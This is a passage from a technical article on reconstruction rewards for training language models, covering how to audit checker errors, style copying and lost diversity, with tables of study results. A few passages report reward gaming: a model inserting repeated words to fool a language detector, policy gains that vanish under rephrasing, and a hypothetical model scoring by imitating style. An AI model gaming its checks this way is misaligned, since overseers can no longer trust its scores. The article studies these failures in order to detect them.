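| Original model | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.125 |
| Fiction training only | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.174 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.167 |
| Both (DIVLM) | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.226 |

Ten stories from the original model covered about two of the nine available genres on average, and ten from DIVLM covered more than three. The trained model was still less varied than people, whose stories for the same prompts had a semantic distance of 0.297. Reinforcement learning alone achieved little, perhaps because the original model rarely wrote anything unusual enough for the reward to reinforce.

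The coverage scores use the same kinds of labels as the reward, so they were likely to improve. For a more independent comparison, three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. DIVLM averaged 3.87 for diversity and 4.02 for quality. DQO, another method for increasing variety, had almost the same quality but scored only 2.82 for diversity. The readers didn't rate the original model, so their scores don't show how much DIVLM improved it.

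Labelling endings by genre and tone would not help with the bridge, because a report about a crack and one about high winds could share both. A builder would have to label the cause of the closure instead, and have a judge check each ending against the visible words before giving any bonus. "Of high winds" could then earn full credit without appearing in an answer key. But a reward for an even spread would push the policy towards giving each of the three reasons a third of the time, although only a fifth of writers mention the lorry. Where the visible text allows only one good answer, the same reward would encourage the policy to invent others unless the judge was strict enough to reject them.

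## Checking a trained model for rejected answers, copied style and lost variety

With any of these rewards, a model's score can rise even as it stops giving some valid answers or picks up the authors' habits. A builder can check for both problems with one audit before training and three comparisons afterwards.

| Step | Measure | Warning sign | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rejected outputs | Share that readers accept as valid | The reward rejects some valid answers more often than others | Readers disagree about borderline answers |
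| Swap style and content | Change in reward after each swap | Restyling costs more than changing the content | Style and content are hard to separate in fiction |
| Count different answers | Groups of valid outputs; success within several attempts | Fewer groups, or a success curve that stays flat | Grouping errors hide part of the change |
| Compare with controls | The same measures on other models | More narrowing than in the controls at equal quality | Most controls need their own training run |

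### Auditing the rejected outputs

The builder samples outputs from the untrained policy, scores them and draws 200 that scored 0, each from a different prompt. A probability reward rarely gives an exact 0, so with that reward the builder can draw outputs whose reasoning scored below the group average. Two readers see the visible text and the output, but not the hidden text, and decide whether the output is acceptable. The builder should mix in unlabeled real hidden texts and sentences from unrelated documents, to identify readers who are too strict and reject many of the real texts, or too lenient and accept the unrelated sentences.

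Suppose the readers accept 60 of the 200 outputs. The estimated acceptance rate is then 30%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 6 percentage points. This margin assumes that each output comes from a different prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight outputs to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53. If the 200 outputs came from 25 groups of eight with that correlation, they would carry about as much information as 42 independent outputs, and the margin would be about 14 points.

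The readers then see the hidden texts and sort the 60 valid outputs. Suppose 20 paraphrase the hidden text and 40 give a different answer. A judge that compares meanings would accept only the 20 paraphrases. For the other 40, the builder has to hide different passages, collect more targets or use a judge that checks validity.

The 30% is the share of rejected outputs that are valid. The false-negative rate, the share of valid outputs that the reward rejects, can be much higher. If the policy wrote 1,000 outputs and the reward accepted 100, all of them valid, then about 270 of the 900 rejected outputs are also valid, and the reward has rejected about 270 of 370 valid outputs, or 73%.

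A checker can reject correct answers even in maths, where a question usually has one correct value. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 model responses that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong. They counted a response as correct only if two language models both labelled it correct, and 38.5% of the responses met that test. They then checked 200 of those by hand and found one mistake. The hand check covered only responses that both models had accepted, so it can't show how many correct ones the models missed, and the true share could be higher.

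Two language models are cheaper than two readers, but they may make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that the errors of nine leading judge models overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. The two models in *TinyV* were also given the reference answer. That is reasonable in maths, but a model given "inspectors found a crack" as the reference may mark "of high winds" wrong simply because it differs.

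If a language model supplies the reward, the builder should audit accepted outputs as well as rejected ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared two checkers on 500 maths items. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. The model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

### When wrong rejections average out

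A high false-negative rate does not by itself predict a bad model. If errors depend only on whether an output is valid, Gupta and Joshi explain, the average training signal keeps its direction and shrinks by a factor of

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

With a false-negative rate of 73% and no false positives, J is 0.27, so learning is roughly a quarter as fast. Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one cited study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a maths test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, against 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed. Random errors can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed or the model is penalised for moving away from its starting point.

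Exact match on the bridge sentence rejects the crack 50% of the time, high winds 70% and the lorry 80%, so its errors are not of this kind. For a policy that writes the three reasons in the right proportions, the overall false-negative rate is 62%. Random rejections at that rate would favour none of the three reasons, whereas exact match favours the crack.

The audit therefore has to compare how often the reward rejects different valid answers to the same prompt, which requires more than one hidden text per prompt. The builder could ask ten people to complete each of 50 openings, as in a cloze experiment, and score every valid output against all ten completions of its opening.

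Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when a checker consistently rejects one form of correct answer. They trained models on arithmetic with a checker that gave 0 to correct answers containing a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and eventually scored about as well as models trained with a clean checker. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. An OLMo model added repeated English words that confused the language detector.

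In arithmetic, a model can avoid the rejected form and still give the right number, but a model that learns to avoid "of high winds" loses the reason itself. For text with several good answers, the effect is therefore probably worse than the delay that Egashira and colleagues found. Natural errors may also be harder to avoid than one formatting mark. Gupta and Joshi report that the models in *TinyV* averaged 51.8 with the original checker and 54.5 with its false negatives repaired.

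Avoidance also makes the false-negative rate misleading after training. The share of the policy's valid answers that exact match rejects falls from 62% to 50% because the policy has stopped giving the other answers and writes only about the crack. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. The builder should also keep the valid alternatives from the first audit and count how many of them the trained model still produces.

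### Swapping style and content

A test for copied style needs two edited versions of each hidden text, one with the same content in a different style and one with different content in the same style. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested maths checkers in a similar way, using some rewrites that were certain to preserve an answer's meaning and others that were certain to change it. In the first set, spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of one checker's wrong rejections. In the second, a checker accepted numbers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and never below that.

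For a probability reward, the builder inserts each version after the model's reasoning and measures how much the reasoning raises that version's log-probability. Subtracting the log-probability without reasoning is essential because some versions are easier to predict from the start. The table gives invented gains, in nats, for two models that earn the same reward on the original text.

| Version of the hidden text | Model A | Model B |
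|---|---|---|
| Original: "inspectors found a crack in the deck" | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| New style: "they had a look and the deck's cracked" | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| New content: "inspectors found no fault in the deck" | −0.5 | +2.7 |

Model A loses 0.4 when the text is restyled and 3.5 when its content is changed, so its reasoning mostly predicts what happened. Model B loses 2.6 from restyling and 0.3 from changed content, so its reasoning mostly predicts how a newspaper would put it. Restyling accounts for about 10% of A's total loss and 90% of B's. A builder can track this share on new texts during training. If it rises along with the reward, the model is probably gaining by imitating style, as the earlier 20-token calculation suggested it could.

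If a reward scores the model's written output, the builder tests it by rewriting the output and leaving the hidden text unchanged. Gupta and Joshi describe one such test on a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. When the researchers rephrased the responses of a policy trained against this model, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared. The reworded answers in *DARL* tested only a change of wording.

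Prose is harder to edit than numbers. A person has to check that each restyled version keeps the content. Using several styles is better than using one, because a language model's rewrites tend to sound like a language model. In a story, a blunt sentence and a lyrical one may give different impressions of the same character, so part of the loss from restyling can be a real loss of content.

The swaps test the reward, but the builder also needs to check whether the model's own writing has changed. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a good design for this in *Narrative Flattening*. They cut human stories at four points and had four versions of the same 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them, one from each successive training stage: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses) and reinforcement learning with checkable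 rewards. A separate model then turned each continuation into numbers that capture its style but little of its content.

These results are for stories from *The New Yorker*. A distance of 0 would mean the two collections of styles were the same.

| Training stage | Distance from human style | Spread of style across stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.84 |
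| Preference training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The model's style became much more uniform while moving away from that of the human authors. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that training after pretraining moves outputs away from human text, using word-for-word overlap with a large human corpus as one measure. Copying from the hidden texts should move the model's style towards theirs, so the direction of the change helps to identify its cause in a way that a drop in spread alone doesn't.

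Neither study isolates the effect of a reconstruction reward, and a search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that does. Any claim about how these rewards affect a model's style in free writing is therefore still a prediction based on how the scores work.

### Counting answers that differ in meaning

To measure diversity, the builder samples the same prompt several times and counts the different answers. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, take ten samples and treat two outputs as different only if someone who had read one would benefit from reading the other. A retelling of the same plot with new character names doesn't count. They labelled 1,100 pairs by this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The program then goes through the ten samples in order, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group for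 any sample that matches none.

In early 2025, ten samples from GPT-4o fell into 2.88 groups on average, and ten from Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell into 1.76. Both models are now old. The Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters produced the most groups, 6.74, but scored 2.81 out of 10 on a measure that combines novelty with quality. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters produced fewer groups, 5.66, but scored higher, at 4.63. A builder should therefore count only groups of valid answers.

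The classifier agreed with people on only 79% of the test pairs, and errors at that rate can hide much of a change in variety. If it made independent errors on 21% of all comparisons, it would sort ten outputs with the same meaning into about two groups, and ten with different meanings into only about five. A measured fall from five groups to two could therefore be a real fall from ten different answers to one. Near-identical outputs are presumably easier to recognise, as the score of 1.76 suggests.

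Fixed labels may be more reliable where the builder knows the likely answers. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos had a language model label stories by genre, style and tone, its labels agreed with people's 89.9% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (91.6%). In the bridge example, a judge could label each answer by the cause it gives for the closure. But ten samples will sometimes miss a real alternative. If the policy names the lorry in 20% of its answers, a set of ten will have no lorry 11% of the time. If it names the lorry in 5%, that rises to 60%, so the builder needs to average over many prompts.

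Success within *k* attempts means that at least one of *k* outputs has the same meaning as the hidden text. This measure makes the hidden text useful again, because only a policy with varied outputs can match the different answers that appear across many hidden texts. The table compares a policy that writes the three reasons in the right proportions with one that always names the crack.

| Attempts | Right proportions | Always the crack |
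|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 8 | 95% | 50% |

A builder who looked only at single attempts would prefer the second policy. If the trained model beats the untrained one with few attempts but falls behind as the attempts increase, its answers have probably become less varied. A policy can also do well with many attempts by guessing wildly, so the builder should report the share of valid outputs beside the curve.

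### Why entropy alone misleads

Entropy is easier to measure than either of these, because a program can compute it from the model's probabilities. But it treats different wordings of the same reason as different outputs. A policy that names only the crack, in ten equally likely wordings, has an entropy of 2.30 using natural logarithms. A policy that gives all three reasons in the right proportions, with one wording for each, has an entropy of 1.03. By entropy, the policy with a single reason looks more than twice as varied. Fluent nonsense can also have high entropy.

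The opposite mistake can happen when a model reasons first. In the earlier policy, every chain gives 90% to one reason, so the entropy after any one chain is only 0.39, while the entropy of its answers overall is about 1.05. Builders usually log next-token entropy, which is low after each of these chains and can therefore understate the variety of the answers. Gupta and Joshi's proposed reporting rules advise against relying on entropy as a sign of healthy training. Near-zero entropy across whole outputs shows that the model repeats itself, but higher entropy doesn't show that its outputs contain more distinct ideas.

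Outputs can also repeat the same words when a comparison of meanings would count them as different, as with two stories about lighthouse keepers that have different plots. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI for 20,000 stories, using simple requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and the name Elias in 26.5%. A builder should therefore also list the most common names, places and jobs across all the outputs, though this list won't catch plots that repeat with new names.

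How often the models had seen such stories does not fully explain the pattern. Hamilton and Mimno searched the data used to train OLMo 3 after pretraining and found 78,958 stories, of which 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% for preference training and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. They suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards the safest stories. They leave the question open, but any explanation must apply to training that uses no hidden text.

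### Comparing with models that never saw the reward

A drop in diversity after training on hidden texts doesn't show that the hidden texts caused it, because other kinds of training also narrow a model. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that straight after supervised fine-tuning, before any reward is used, answers sampled from the same model to the same prompt already read like paraphrases of one another. In *Narrative Flattening*, most of the loss came at the next stage. The spread of style among five continuations of the same opening fell to 0.83 of its pretraining level after fine-tuning, and to around 0.4 after preference training and reinforcement learning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), the distance in meaning between the outputs of different models fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement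 learning.

The studies use different measures, which may be why they disagree about which stage matters most. The first step in *Narrative Flattening* also changed the prompt from a bare story opening to an instruction, so fine-tuning isn't the only possible cause of the narrowing at that step. Together, the studies suggest that a builder who starts from a finished chat model may see little further narrowing because most of the variety has already gone. Starting from a version from before preference training would give a more sensitive test.

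The untrained model is the first control, and the builder should prompt it in the same way as the trained one. Its style may vary too much, though. The pretrained OLMo model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' did, so some narrowing from that level would be an improvement. Human continuations of the same openings are a better upper benchmark for variety.

The second control is supervised fine-tuning on the same hidden texts, which separates the effect of the reward from that of the documents. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 factual questions unanswered, compared with 103 for a version trained with reinforcement learning and 102 for a version with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. Without the supervised version, the drop would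 have looked like an effect of the rewards.

The third control keeps the same prompts and algorithm but uses a different reward, ideally a judge of validity. A random reward is also useful because it shows how much changes when the score contains no information. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised one Qwen maths model's test score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

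All these comparisons should be made at equal quality. Suppose six of the untrained model's ten outputs are valid and cover all three reasons, while the other four are different kinds of nonsense. Those ten outputs form seven groups. If a trained model writes ten valid outputs covering the same three reasons, they form only three groups, although the model has lost only the nonsense. To avoid mistaking this for lost variety, the builder can sample from each model until it has produced ten valid outputs and count the groups among those. This method gives the weaker model more attempts, and Tu and colleagues find that several reported gains shrink or disappear once both models get the same number. The builder should therefore also publish the success curves with equal attempts.

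Suppose the ten valid outputs contain this many reasons on average:

| Model | Different valid reasons |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the hidden texts | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with a judge of validity | 2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with exact match | 1.4 |

The exact-match model lost 1.5 reasons, while the model trained with a judge of validity, which did not have to match a hidden text, lost 0.4. The difference of 1.1 is the best estimate of the loss caused by matching. If the judge-trained model had also fallen to 1.4 reasons, replacing the hidden text with a judge would not have helped, and the builder would need to look at the training algorithm or the starting model instead.

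A difference of that size could still come from chance in a single run, so each version needs several runs. The comparison also needs a second model family, because the large gains from random rewards on Qwen models did not carry over to Llama or OLMo. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.
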